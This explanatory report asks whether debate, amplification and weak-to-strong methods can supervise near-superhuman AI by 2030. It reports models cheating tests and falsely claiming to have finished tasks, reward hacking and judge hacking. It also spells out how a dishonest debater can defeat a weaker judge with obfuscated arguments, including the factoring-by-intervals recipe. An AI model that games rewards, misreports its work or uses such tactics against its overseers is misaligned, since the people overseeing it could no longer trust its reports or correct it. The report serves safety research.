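# Will debate, amplification and weak-to-strong methods be ready to supervise near-superhuman AI by 2030?

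## What the methods are and what being ready would mean

Scalable oversight is an area of AI safety research that studies how a weaker supervisor, either a person or a less capable AI model, can reliably judge the work of a stronger AI system. Developers want to use these judgments to train the stronger system and to check its work before anyone acts on it. Three of the best-known proposals are debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge; amplification, in which a person splits a hard task into pieces that AI assistants can handle; and weak-to-strong generalization, in which a strong model learns from a weak model's imperfect labels and may outperform the weak model.

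The deadline is 2030 because several published safety plans assume that transformative AI may arrive by around then. Transformative AI means systems that change the economy and the pace of research on the scale of an industrial revolution. A method that becomes dependable in 2035 would be too late for a developer following one of those plans.

### Why human ratings stop working

Suppose a company wants to know whether a new training technique makes its models more honest. It gives the job to an AI agent, which runs the experiments and delivers a forty-page paper with 60,000 lines of code. According to the paper, the technique works. But the code mistakenly includes some of the test questions in the training data, so the honesty scores are too high.

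The usual way to train such an agent is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare outputs, a separate reward model learns to predict their ratings, and training pushes the agent toward whatever the reward model scores highly. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) lists the assumptions behind RLHF, including that raters recognize good work when they see it. A rater with one afternoon to review the example paper will probably miss the leaked questions and give the paper a high mark. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the similar example of a million lines of complicated code, where no human could reliably tell whether the code follows the user's intentions or is safe to run.

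One missed error would be tolerable, but training repeats the rating a great many times. The agent loses reward only for mistakes that raters catch, so the errors that remain are the ones people are worst at seeing. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), makes this argument about AI-written safety research. The general problem is called reward hacking, which means earning a high reward by exploiting errors in how people or programs score the work, instead of doing the task well. Models already do this. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples, according to developers' figures that Bowkis and colleagues cite. They add that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch, but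 expect this to change as the tasks get harder to check.

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces the human rater with an AI judge, which supplies the reward, often by comparing outputs with a written list of principles. In this report, a judge is the human or weaker AI model that decides who won a debate or whether an answer is correct. RLAIF solves the shortage of raters, since an AI judge can read every paper the agent writes. But it doesn't help with the leaked questions if the judge misses them too, and the agent can then learn to persuade the judge instead of being right, which is called judge hacking.

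How serious these problems are depends on the task. A program can check whether code passes its tests or whether a formal proof is valid, and Bowkis and colleagues call such tasks crisp. A fuzzy task is one whose success no program can check, such as open-ended research or advice. In the example, whether the code runs is crisp and whether the evidence supports the paper's conclusion is fuzzy. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy for people, such as telling whether a picture contains a bus. The dangerous ones are those that people systematically misjudge. The history of science has many examples. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted a luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light, without evidence for it, and physics recovered because later experiments exposed the error. If people wrongly judge a powerful AI system to be safe, there might not be time to correct the mistake.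 *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for AISI's alignment team, classes tasks with this difficulty as "unsafe to verify".

Hard-to-verify tasks are a loose category. In *9 kinds of hard-to-verify tasks*, Cleo Nardo (2026) compares dividing tasks into easy and hard to verify with dividing birds into ravens and non-ravens. If that is right, success on one kind of hard-to-verify task is only weak evidence about another.

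### The three procedures

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game for two AI debaters and a human judge. Both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, then the judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. Each debater's training reward depends on winning. On the example paper, a defender claims that the conclusion stands and a critic claims that it fails. The critic points out that a file of training data overlaps with a file of test questions. If the defender replies that a later script removes the duplicates, the judge has one script to read instead of 60,000 lines. The full case for or against the paper is an enormous tree of points and counterpoints, but the judge has less to read because a debate between strong opponents follows a single path through it. The debaters learn by playing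 against copies of themselves. After training, the system can answer questions without a debate.

Debate rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie," which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical question to be tested in each setting. Go suits debate because a novice who cannot tell whether a champion program's move is good can let another copy of the program reply, watch the game to its end and count the score. Research papers have no final score. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike and colleagues (2018) asked whether the claim holds where statements are hard to fact-check, and whether people can judge debaters who are better than they are at persuasion and deception. Another problem is the obfuscated argument, a false argument split into so many plausible steps that neither debater can find the flawed one.

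Researchers test whether the opponent in a debate adds anything by comparing debate with consultancy, in which one AI argues for one answer unopposed. In open consultancy, the AI chooses which answer to defend. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) let the judge question the consultant and, as a simpler comparison, also had the judge answer alone.

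Amplification replaces the argument with a division of labour. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed it in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018) for tasks "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or securing a large computer network. A person receives a question and breaks it into subquestions, which copies of the current AI model answer. The person combines the answers into one, and the model is then trained to produce that combined answer directly. The next round starts from the improved model. For the example paper, the person might ask whether the code implements the method as described, whether the training and test data overlap, and whether the effect is larger than chance would produce. The question about overlap is broken down in the same way, file by file. At first the model answers at random, so the person does all the work, but later the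 person mostly coordinates. If everything goes well, the final model approximates what an exponentially large team of copies of that person would conclude.

The safety argument for this, as Dung and Mai present it, is that every ability of the stronger model originates in human supervision. That seems too quick, since Christiano and colleagues themselves note that training discards the decomposition and that the finished model may solve the task in a totally different way. The method also requires breaking hard questions into easier ones. Christiano and colleagues' experiments could not test whether people can do this for real work, because a hand-written algorithm broke up the questions.

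Weak-to-strong generalization accepts that the supervision will be poor. Burns and colleagues, then at OpenAI, replaced the human supervisor with a small model so that they could study the problem cheaply. They fine-tune the small model on correct answers and let it label new examples, errors included. They then fine-tune a much stronger model on those labels. Separately, they fine-tune the strong model on correct answers, which gives a ceiling. The measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

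PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

With a teacher at 60% accuracy, a student at 70% and a ceiling at 80%, the PGR is 0.5. The student might simply copy the teacher's errors, which training in a sense encourages. The hope is that a strong model already has a good internal representation of the task, so weak labels only need to bring it out. In the example, junior reviewers would label papers sound or unsound, and the model would have to learn from those labels to identify sound papers rather than papers a junior reviewer would accept. In the experiments, students consistently outscored their teachers, but Burns and colleagues presented their techniques as proofs of concept and did not recommend deploying them.

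Debate and amplification try to make the supervisor better, while weak-to-strong generalization leaves the supervisor as it is and relies on the student to learn the right lesson from bad labels, or to "just generalize correctly", as Peter Hase puts it in the lecture slides *Scalable Reward Learning*. Jan Leike, in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, observes that either approach could solve the problem alone if it worked perfectly. The two can also be combined, and Ansh Radhakrishnan (2023) sketches several hybrids in *Scalable Oversight and Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. In one, a person and several weak assistants work through a task by amplification, and a stronger model trains on their answers with some noise added, in the hope that it learns something more robust than how to imitate the team. The terminology is unsettled. *Is weak-to-strong generalization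 an alignment technique?* (2025) points out that a broad definition of scalable oversight would cover weak-to-strong work, yet people usually discuss the two separately.

### Sandwiching

The most important case is one where nobody knows the right answer, but then nobody can score an experiment either. Sandwiching gets round this by using a task on which the AI model is more capable than ordinary participants and less capable than experts. The non-experts work with the model, without help from the experts, until they believe they have got it to perform reliably. The experts then mark the result. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) took this design from a 2021 proposal by Ajeya Cotra. For the example paper, people who have never trained a model would use AI help to judge whether the paper is sound, and machine-learning researchers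 who know about the leaked questions would grade their judgements.

Bowman and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, ran a simplified version with multiple-choice questions, so that an answer key could replace the experts. Participants could chat freely with a language model. One set of questions, MMLU, came largely from practice exams at school, university and professional level. The other, QuALITY, was about stories of about 5,000 words, and participants had five minutes for each of its questions.

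| | Exam questions (MMLU) | Timed reading (QuALITY) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best setting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Participants with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People and model together beat either one alone, but the experiment had only ten participants, and the researchers left out two of them because they did far better unaided than the rest. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which no supervisor of a superhuman system will be able to do. Perhaps the most worrying result is that the participants were overconfident. When their pooled vote on an MMLU question reached its maximum confidence of 99%, the answer was right 81% of the time. The whole gain came from plain chat, without debate or decomposition, so researchers have to show that any more elaborate method improves on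 it.

### Five tests of readiness

The five tests below are this report's own, and no laboratory has adopted them as a standard. The same version of a method must pass all five. If there is a proof about one version of debate and a training gain from a different version, neither version is a method that anyone should depend on.

1. There is an argument that honesty wins. Ideally this is a proof, with assumptions that people can check, that an honest system does better under the method than a dishonest one. For weak-to-strong generalization the equivalent is an account of why the student drifts toward the truth and away from its teacher's errors. The reason for asking is that experiments run out: Bowkis and colleagues note that researchers can currently test alignment methods reliably only on models weaker than humans. Jacob Pfau (2025), in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, describes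 AISI's alignment team as using both proofs and experiments to evaluate solutions.

2. The method beats simple baselines. Depending on the method, these include a judge working alone, consultancy, ordinary chat and naive training on weak labels. AI help of almost any kind may improve on an unaided judge, so that comparison by itself says little about debate. Radhakrishnan would go further and have each family of methods compared with the other.

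3. The gain survives training pressure. A judge may do well on arguments from a model that has never trained against that judge and much worse once thousands of rounds of training have selected for whatever wins. Bowman's participants faced a fixed model, so their results are silent on this. Any method that supplies a training reward will meet this pressure in use, and a judge that fails under it teaches the system to mislead.

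4. The method works on fuzzy tasks. Where a program can check the answer, developers can mostly use the program. The need is greatest in work like the example paper, and greater still in conceptual research, which Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, expects to be harder to evaluate because the main way to check it is for people to think about it. Test sets lean the other way. *Benchmarking Real Work* makes the case that existing capability evaluations contain too few fuzzy tasks, and multiple-choice questions contain none.

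5. Developers use the method to train frontier models, the most capable of their time, and measure what it does. Cost is one reason. Dung and Mai count an unwillingness to pay a "safety tax", such as a loss of performance, among the general ways in which safety techniques fail, and a method that works in a small study may be too slow or expensive for a full training run. The measurement matters as much as the use: a laboratory that adds AI critics to its training and never runs a comparison without them cannot tell whether its models became more honest or only more convincing.

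## The obfuscated-arguments problem

A debate can expose a false argument quickly only if the honest debater knows where the flaw is. When researchers at OpenAI tested debate with people in place of AI systems, they found that honest debaters often didn't know. If dishonest debaters can exploit this, there is no general argument that honest debaters will win.

### Debates between people

*Writeup* describes experiments that Barnes, Christiano and colleagues ran in the second half of 2019. Two people who understood a physics question well debated it in front of a judge who didn't. One honestly defended the right answer, while the other defended a clearly worse answer by any means available. The questions came from the book *Thinking Physics*. One question asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The team wanted judges to find the right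 answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. They set the bar this high because honesty was supposed to have a systematic advantage, which a small statistical gain over a baseline would not show.

At first the debaters wrote whatever they liked, in turns of up to 350 characters, and crowd workers judged the transcripts. The workers rushed, so the team brought in smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on each debate and could question the debaters. Debates still failed too often. The dishonest debater dodged questions, pretended not to understand them and kept the discussion away from weak points.

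So the team changed the rules, and then changed them again whenever somebody found a new trick. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, a follow-up from 2020, list the main changes:

| What the dishonest debater did | Rule the team added |
|---|---|
| Dodged questions and changed the subject | Each side makes a few short claims, the other side objects, and the next round covers one disputed claim only |
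| Made claims that were each true but misleading together | The debaters may also dispute whether the claims support the answer |
| Used an ambiguous phrase and chose its meaning later | Cross-examination |
| Returned to the same point forever | A debater pays part of their score to choose the next claim |
| Claimed 99.99% confidence where 98% was right | The score depends on how accurate the stated probabilities are |

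Cross-examination dealt with debaters who switched between meanings of a term. In one example, a dishonest debater claimed that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement increases and the water spills over. If "the iceberg" includes the air, its displacement doesn't increase, and if it means only the ice, the displacement increases but the water need not spill. The debater used whichever meaning suited the part of the argument under attack. Cross-examination lets the opponent question a copy of the debater, saved when the original statement was made. The copy answers without seeing which claim comes under attack later, so it has to commit to one meaning or risk contradicting itself. An AI model is easy to copy. In the human debates, a teammate who had read only the earlier part of the debate could answer instead.

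Beth Barnes, who led this work, told Filan (2021) that the team thought it had fixed the ambiguity and the evasion. One problem remained after every change to the rules. The rules treated an argument as sound if the opponent could not point to a flaw, so a dishonest debater could win by making up a very large, slightly wrong argument. The honest debater knew something was wrong with it but couldn't say what.

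### A flaw that neither side can locate

Barnes and Christiano define an obfuscated argument as one with too many steps to check one by one, where both debaters know the conclusion is false but neither knows which few steps are wrong. The honest debater can truthfully say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

An honest debater may also need a long argument in which every step matters, so the judge can't tell true arguments from false ones by how they look. The dishonest debater can claim that the honest argument contains a mistake they can't locate. Whether the argument is sound or flawed, the judge sees a complicated argument that only one debater trusts, and nearly every step the judge checks is correct. If the judge accepts such arguments whenever the opponent fails to show a flaw, false ones get through. If the judge rejects them all, debaters gain nothing by using this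 trick, but many true conclusions also lose, and the developer can't use much of what the stronger AI system knows.

Barnes and Christiano give a simple recipe for building such an argument in formal logic. To defend a false claim F, a debater chooses a statement A that has an even chance of being true and makes two claims, "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one is false. If A is true, it is the second, because F is false; otherwise it is the first. Anyone who is unsure about A is equally unsure which claim to attack. The debater can then split each claim again with a new uncertain statement. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, one of which is false.

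As far as the two researchers could tell, informal versions of this worked for every physics question they had been studying. The honest arguments were also long, and two of them already had about 30 claims each with less than half of the argument written out. The judge often needed to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on a single claim, which the researchers thought was probably unreasonable. An experienced physicist might still find the dishonest argument suspicious, perhaps because it uses forces where energy would be simpler. But that suspicion comes from having solved many problems and is hard to justify to a layperson in a debate.

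### Factoring with a thousand intervals

The odds are easiest to calculate for prime numbers. Suppose the dishonest debater claims that a 600-digit number, N, is prime, when it is the product of two secret primes. Both debaters can run the Miller–Rabin test, which quickly shows that N is not prime but doesn't find its factors. Nobody knows an efficient way to find them, and RSA encryption depends on this.

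The smaller factor must be less than the square root of N. The dishonest debater therefore divides the numbers from 2 up to the square root into 1,000 intervals, chosen so that the factor is equally likely to be in any of them, and claims that each interval contains no factor. Only one of these claims is false. The honest debater can only challenge one at random, so the chance of picking the false one is 1 in 1,000.

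Even a lucky guess doesn't win the debate, because the interval is still far too large for the judge to search. The dishonest debater splits it into 1,000 smaller intervals, and the honest debater's chance of guessing right both times is 1 in 1,000,000. After a third split, the chance of being right every time is one in a billion. It takes about 100 rounds to reach single numbers, which a judge could check by division. By then the honest debater's chance of success is no better than if they had tried to guess the factor outright. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes the same strategy for an unspecified number of intervals. The original mathematical case for debate, from 2018, didn't face this problem because it gave the debaters unlimited computing power, so they could simply factor N.

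In other debates, the honest side can check the parts. In an example from Barnes and colleagues, the dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight, and supports this partly by claiming that five of them are no greater than 10. The honest debater counts four and objects. The dishonest debater then claims that two primes lie between 5 and 10, and cross-examination establishes that "between" excludes 5. The judge only has to see that 7 is the one prime in that range. Both debates divide up a range of numbers, but here the honest debater always knows which part is wrong, so finding the error doesn't depend on luck.

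Debate may or may not expose the leaked test questions in the earlier example paper, depending on what the critic knows. If the critic knows which file contains the leak, a debate will expose it quickly. But both AI systems may suspect a leak only because the honesty scores are implausibly high. The defender can then divide the 60,000 lines of code into a thousand pieces and claim that each is correct, and the critic has to guess which one is wrong.

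Barnes and Christiano don't believe that factoring would defeat a real debate. The honest debater can present the fairly short proof that the primality test works and argue that a mistake in it would be much easier to find than a factor of N. A judge could also learn to distrust arguments by intervals. The physics arguments worried them more because they had no such obvious feature for a judge to distrust.

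If Barnes and Christiano are right, a judge can rely on a long argument only if it is small enough that random checks would find a single flaw, or robust enough that only a large number of flaws could overturn it. In the first case debate adds little, since a developer who can run that many checks could have the debaters write out their whole argument and have a model read all of it. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions fit neither case. Experts can often be 90% confident of an answer but unable to write, in a reasonable time, an argument for it that a layperson could check step by step.

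### Why amplification has the same problem

Amplification has no dishonest debater, but like debate, it relies on splitting questions into subquestions. Barnes described both methods to Filan as ways of using the same tree of questions.

Suppose a person using amplification wants to know whether N is prime and asks the model 1,000 questions, each about whether N has a factor in a particular interval. One interval does contain a factor, but a model that can't factor N answers "no factor" every time and is right 999 times. The person combines the answers and concludes that N is prime, and the next model is trained on that conclusion, all without anyone intending it. A reply beneath Barnes and Christiano's post describes the general form, in which the person picks a decomposition that includes questions the model can't answer. The person can't always tell this decomposition from a good one without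 unpacking the entire tree.

That reply promised a longer post on amplification, but a later commenter couldn't find one. So the case against amplification has had much less scrutiny than the case against debate, although what there is of it seems sound. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) also counts amplification among the methods that suffer from obfuscated arguments. Weak-to-strong generalization doesn't break tasks into parts, so it avoids this problem.

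### How often it would happen

The evidence is weaker than some later citations suggest. Barnes told Filan that her team had not "robustly experimentally shown" that dishonest debaters can use obfuscated arguments successfully. The team had come up with a number of these arguments and judged that a debater could become good at producing them with practice. Nobody had systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. Yet Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that obfuscation "emerged naturally" in this work and is a likely result in some settings. Their claim relies heavily on a small set of debates between people, some of whom had designed the rules.

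Safety researchers nonetheless take the problem seriously. AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) names it as the primary failure mode for one of the sketch's central claims. The claim is that a debate reaches roughly the verdict a judge would reach after seeing every branch of the argument. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists obfuscated arguments among the remaining problems and describes ways around them as an area of active research.

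In June 2025, Brown-Cohen and Irving announced prover-estimator debate, a protocol with a proof that debaters gain nothing by obfuscating. Barnes praised the mathematics in a comment, but she did not think it should change many minds about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods based on decomposition. Her concern had always been that true arguments get rejected along with false ones. The new protocol still rejects true arguments if their conclusions are too sensitive to small changes in their parts.

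She saw two reasons to hope that the problem is rare in practice. Her recipe for building obfuscated arguments might not work for arbitrary claims, given fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge fits together. Or honest debaters might usually have a compact argument that doesn't collapse at a single error. She thought it plausible that the honest side in her experiments had used the wrong tactics and should have relied more on independent lines of evidence. But she noted that an AI model that has learned a language purely from reading text in it may translate a sentence correctly and have no short argument for why the translation is right.

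A discussion beneath *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post from June 2024, gives some reason to think that factoring is an unusually bad case. One commenter notes that a dishonest debater has to spread the chance of error over many claims, which is easy with factors but may often be hard elsewhere. The reply is that weaker forms of obfuscation are common. For example, an AI system asked for the best possible design might offer the best it has found so far, knowing that more work would turn up a better one. An opponent with more computing time can usually win that debate by finding the better design, whereas factoring has no intermediate stage between having no idea and having the answer.

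Barnes also hopes for a protocol that could tell the cases apart, letting a judge trust a long argument if the debaters could quickly find where any flaw was. They could do so for the proof behind the primality test but not for the thousand intervals. The 2024 post had already described one approach. The opponent multiplies two primes it has chosen, gives the product to a fresh copy of the first debater and asks whether some interval contains a factor. If the copy confidently answers no when the answer is yes, the opponent reveals the factor to expose the bluff. This requires puzzles that have known answers but look just like the real ones, and the post includes a counterexample from cryptography in which making even one such puzzle is hard. The copy could also say that it doesn't know. Nobody has yet found a protocol that tells the cases apart in general.

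Irving, then at AISI, agreed with Barnes's comment. He wanted more debate experiments with people, and datasets designed to probe obfuscated arguments, because he thought follow-up experiments had lacked the statistical power to detect the problem. Barnes replied that she would want well-trained judges who engage deeply with each question, and a standard of very high reliability. Researchers who aim for a statistically significant gain over a baseline need many examples, so each one has to be quick and shallow. Jacob Pfau suggested a dataset of questions about whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, where the debaters can see the proof and the judge can't. This would measure how often honest debaters can find robust arguments when the question is partly a matter of mathematical taste.

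No dataset of the kind Irving described seems to have come out by October 2026, and neither does any test with language models built for this problem, though one could exist in an obscure place. Posts up to September 2026 by Irving, who has since moved to a new research organisation called Resolution, don't announce one. The nearest published work measures other things:

- *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) notes that obfuscation is at least as relevant in philosophy as elsewhere, but its ratings concern the quality of arguments and critiques.
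- *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) asks models to find the first error in a logic proof. There is no debate, and the errors are ones that a careful reader can locate.
- *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses debates with two rounds of speeches on programming and logic problems, which leaves little room for repeated splitting.
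- *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) has human judges, but the debates are about unfamiliar scientific topics and not about arguments with hidden flaws.

A good result in experiments like these is therefore weak evidence that debate would survive an opponent who had learned to obfuscate.

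## Debate protocols with proofs, 2018 to 2026

Experiments have shown little about obfuscation, so the case that honest debaters win rests mainly on mathematical proofs. A proof can cover every strategy open to a dishonest debater, including ones nobody has thought of yet, but only in a simplified model of debate. Since 2018 researchers have made the model more realistic in several steps, most of which added a restriction on the questions a debate can settle.

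### How a proof represents a debate

The proofs belong to computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory an algorithm needs to solve them. The debaters are two algorithms, a defender that argues for its answer to a yes-or-no question and a critic that disputes that answer. The judge is a much weaker algorithm that must run in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.

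The model represents human judgment as an oracle, a black box that answers yes or no to small questions, such as whether a study has an obvious flaw. Its inner workings are hidden, so the only way to learn an answer is to ask. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) explains that in training, a real person has to answer the judge's queries, while the AI model predicts what a person would answer to a debater's queries. Because the judge's queries take up human time, a good protocol needs few of them.

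The black box is also the reason for having two debaters. According to a 1992 theorem, a single untrusted prover can convince a polynomial-time judge of the right answer to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The theorem covers problems with an exact mathematical definition and does not hold when the answer depends on a black box. Debate between two opponents covers the same class of problems and still works when there is a black box.

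### The 2018 result

Irving and colleagues analyzed debate by adding one move at a time. A judge working alone can settle problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve. If an AI system may offer evidence for its answer, the judge can also settle problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. A critic's reply extends the range again, as does each further reply. When the number of moves can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect play by the debaters leads the judge to the right answer on every problem in PSPACE. Examples include playing Go perfectly with a limit on the number of turns, and simulating a physical process for an exponential number of steps.

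Suppose the question is how many primes there are below 2^200. The defender states the total and the number in the lower half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong, and the critic picks out a wrong half. The defender then splits that half in the same way. After 200 rounds the range contains one number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. Apart from that check, the judge only adds and subtracts. The critic, though, must know which half is wrong each time. With the best algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite, the first count alone would take around 2^100 steps, or about 10^30.

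The proof assumes the debaters have enough computing power to solve any problem in PSPACE. Irving and colleagues called the result an analogy and did not expect practical machine learning to achieve this. Real debaters have limited computing power, which makes obfuscated arguments possible.

### Doubly-efficient debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2023 protocol works even when the honest debater is limited to polynomial time and the dishonest one has unlimited time. The defender writes out every step of its reasoning, the critic points to one step as wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the reasoning takes T steps, the honest side needs time only slightly more than proportional to T, and the number of human judgments doesn't grow with T. Obfuscation doesn't work because every step is small enough for a person to check, so an honest critic can go through them one by one until it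 finds the error.

People often disagree, so a more realistic version of the protocol has the oracle answer yes with some probability. In one example, the defender reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn and is told to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. It leaves out one study and estimates that 75% of people would see a clear flaw in it. If the critic objects, human raters judge the study. The defender wins if the share who see a clear flaw is close enough to 75%, and otherwise the critic wins.

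Small errors in such estimates could add up over thousands of steps. The proof therefore also requires that if the oracle's probabilities all shift by at most some small amount, the probability of the final answer shifts by at most K times that amount. The number of human judgments then grows with K² and doesn't depend on T. That is a good result in theory, but the number can still be large. With K = 1, the published protocol checks an estimate to within 1 in 600 and uses about 20 million human judgments to settle one disputed step. A tighter analysis would probably reduce this number a lot.

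The bigger drawback is that the defender has to write out the whole argument. For the example paper with the leaked test questions, it would have to justify all 60,000 lines of code in enough detail that a person could check any of them. A strong AI system may also reach correct answers that can't be justified in this way at a reasonable length. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list this as an open problem and also ask whether the proof could work with debaters that predict human judgments less accurately.

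### Prover-estimator debate

In June 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues went back to splitting claims into subclaims, but with a different job for the critic. It no longer has to find the flaw. It only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true, so they call it the estimator, and they call the defender the prover. The debate runs as follows:

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes.
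2. The prover splits the claim into subclaims, and the estimator gives probabilities for these.
3. The prover picks one subclaim to continue with and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low.
4. The prover splits that subclaim, and so on, until a person can judge what is left.

The prover earns a reward proportional to the estimator's error, but only if it correctly said whether the estimate was too high or too low. In rounds before the last, the error is the difference between the estimator's earlier probability for a claim and the probability implied by its new estimates for the subclaims.

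Recall the dishonest debater who divides the possible factors of N into 1,000 intervals and claims that none contains a factor. The estimator can give each claim a 999 in 1,000 chance of being true. The prover doesn't know where the factor is either, so it will almost certainly pick a true claim, for which the estimate is off by only 1/1,000. After another split the error is at most about one in a million. The prover has nothing to point to and earns almost no reward. (In the actual theorem the prover may make only a few subclaims at a time. The bound on the estimator's computing cost includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims, which is already about a billion for q = 10.)

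A dishonest estimator can argue against a true claim by slightly lowering the probability of every subclaim. No single estimate looks badly wrong, but together they imply that the claim is false. To rule this out, the proof requires a stable way to split the claim into subclaims. A split is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, however the errors coincide. An honest prover that has such a split and knows the answers to its subclaims can always expect a reward above a known minimum.

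Stability affects only how useful the protocol is. A prover with no stable split loses even when it is right, which was Barnes's complaint, but false claims still fail on average. The theorem guarantees that a prover does best in training by answering nearly all questions correctly, but not that the judge's verdict in any particular debate is right.

It also relies on a weak kind of equilibrium, called a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the prover commits to a strategy and the estimator then finds the best response. The proof constructs this response using a procedure that requires the true answers, so nobody could run it. The proof shows that a good estimator of modest size exists, but training would have to find it.

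An earlier preprint defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, which made the theorem wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version includes their correction.

### Block-sensitivity debate

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), by the same three researchers and Jonah Brown-Cohen, presents a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. The defender splits a claim into subclaims and states which are true. The critic then either shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims, or picks one subclaim at random for the next round. The measure of sensitivity, fractional block sensitivity, is the same quantity as ρ.

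In their example, the defender claims that a statistical assumption is justified. Everyone has agreed beforehand that it is justified if a majority of the published papers on it are correct and support it. Suppose the defender lists 66 of 99 papers as correct and supportive. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers are, so at least 17 of the 66 are false entries. A critic who checks one of the 66 at random has at least a 17/66 chance, just over 1/4, of catching a false entry. For any number of papers, if the defender lists two-thirds of them and the claim is false, at least one sixth of all the papers are false entries, so the critic's chance is at least (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4. The sensitivity ρ is the inverse of this chance, so ρ = 4.

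If the defender lists only 50 of the 99, one false entry would reverse the result, so the critic would have to check all 50, and ρ is 50. The protocol sets a limit on ρ in advance, and a defender who exceeds it loses immediately, even if all 50 entries are correct. Li and colleagues think this is reasonable because people's judgments are fuzzy, and a conclusion that depends on all 50 of them being right deserves suspicion.

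With d rounds of splitting, one debate exposes a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ^d. The number of debates needed is therefore on the order of ρ^d, whereas checking every branch means looking at q^d end points if each claim has q subclaims. For ρ = 4 and q = 99, the difference is enormous:

| Rounds of splitting (d) | ρ^d | q^d |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 99 |
| 3 | 64 | 970,299 |
| 5 | 1,024 | about 9.5 billion |

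A single debate will often fail to expose a false claim. Being 99% sure of exposing one takes about 290 three-round debates. But an honest defender with a suitable argument never loses, so one loss is enough to reject the claim.

This is a worst-case guarantee, so it holds for each question separately. Honesty is also a dominant strategy, meaning each debater does best by following the protocol honestly, whatever the other does. Li and colleagues say training toward this kind of equilibrium is much more stable in practice than training toward the Stackelberg kind, but they report no training runs.

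The restriction to stable arguments is severe for some kinds of work. If a conclusion needs every one of q steps to be correct, then ρ = q and the protocol saves nothing. In the example paper, the claim that no file leaks test questions has this problem, since one leaking file makes it false. The defender would do better to repeat the study on many independently built sets of test questions and claim that honesty improved on two thirds of them. That seems a fair requirement for an honesty study, but a mathematical proof can't meet it, because one bad step invalidates the whole proof. For such cases, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggested in the prover-estimator paper that debaters could supply proofs that a computer can check, and use debate only for the fuzzier claims.

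Everyone also has to agree in advance on how the subclaims settle the main claim. Counting papers is a convenient rule, but most of a field can be wrong. Like the other proofs that use an oracle, this one takes the oracle's answers as the standard of truth, so it does not protect against mistakes that most people make.

### Why better protocols need a better model of people

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol of this kind can do much better. Even if the critic is honest and cooperates with the judge, and both can see the whole tree of subclaims, together they need about ρ^d oracle queries when every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ. This count includes both the critic's predictions of human judgments and the judge's questions to real people. To be right 99% of the time with ρ = 4 and three rounds, they need at least 63 queries.

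The proof compares two possible worlds. In the second, people judge just enough of the end points differently to reverse the final answer. The two worlds look the same unless the critic or the judge happens to ask about one of those points. This argument depends on the black box, which ensures that the answer to one question gives no information about the answer to any other.

Real human judgments aren't like that, since people tend to give related answers to related questions. A protocol could do better by using this structure, but the model would then have to describe the structure. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives one example, in which the oracle is a low-degree polynomial, a simple kind of algebraic function, and the judge can verify a calculation with a single query and only one AI system. They regard this as a first step toward oracles that a simple machine-learning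 model could learn. No one knows whether human judgment has any comparably convenient structure. Li and colleagues find it implausible that researchers could gain complete access to the workings of human judgment, something like reading its code, but they think some weaker assumption might help.

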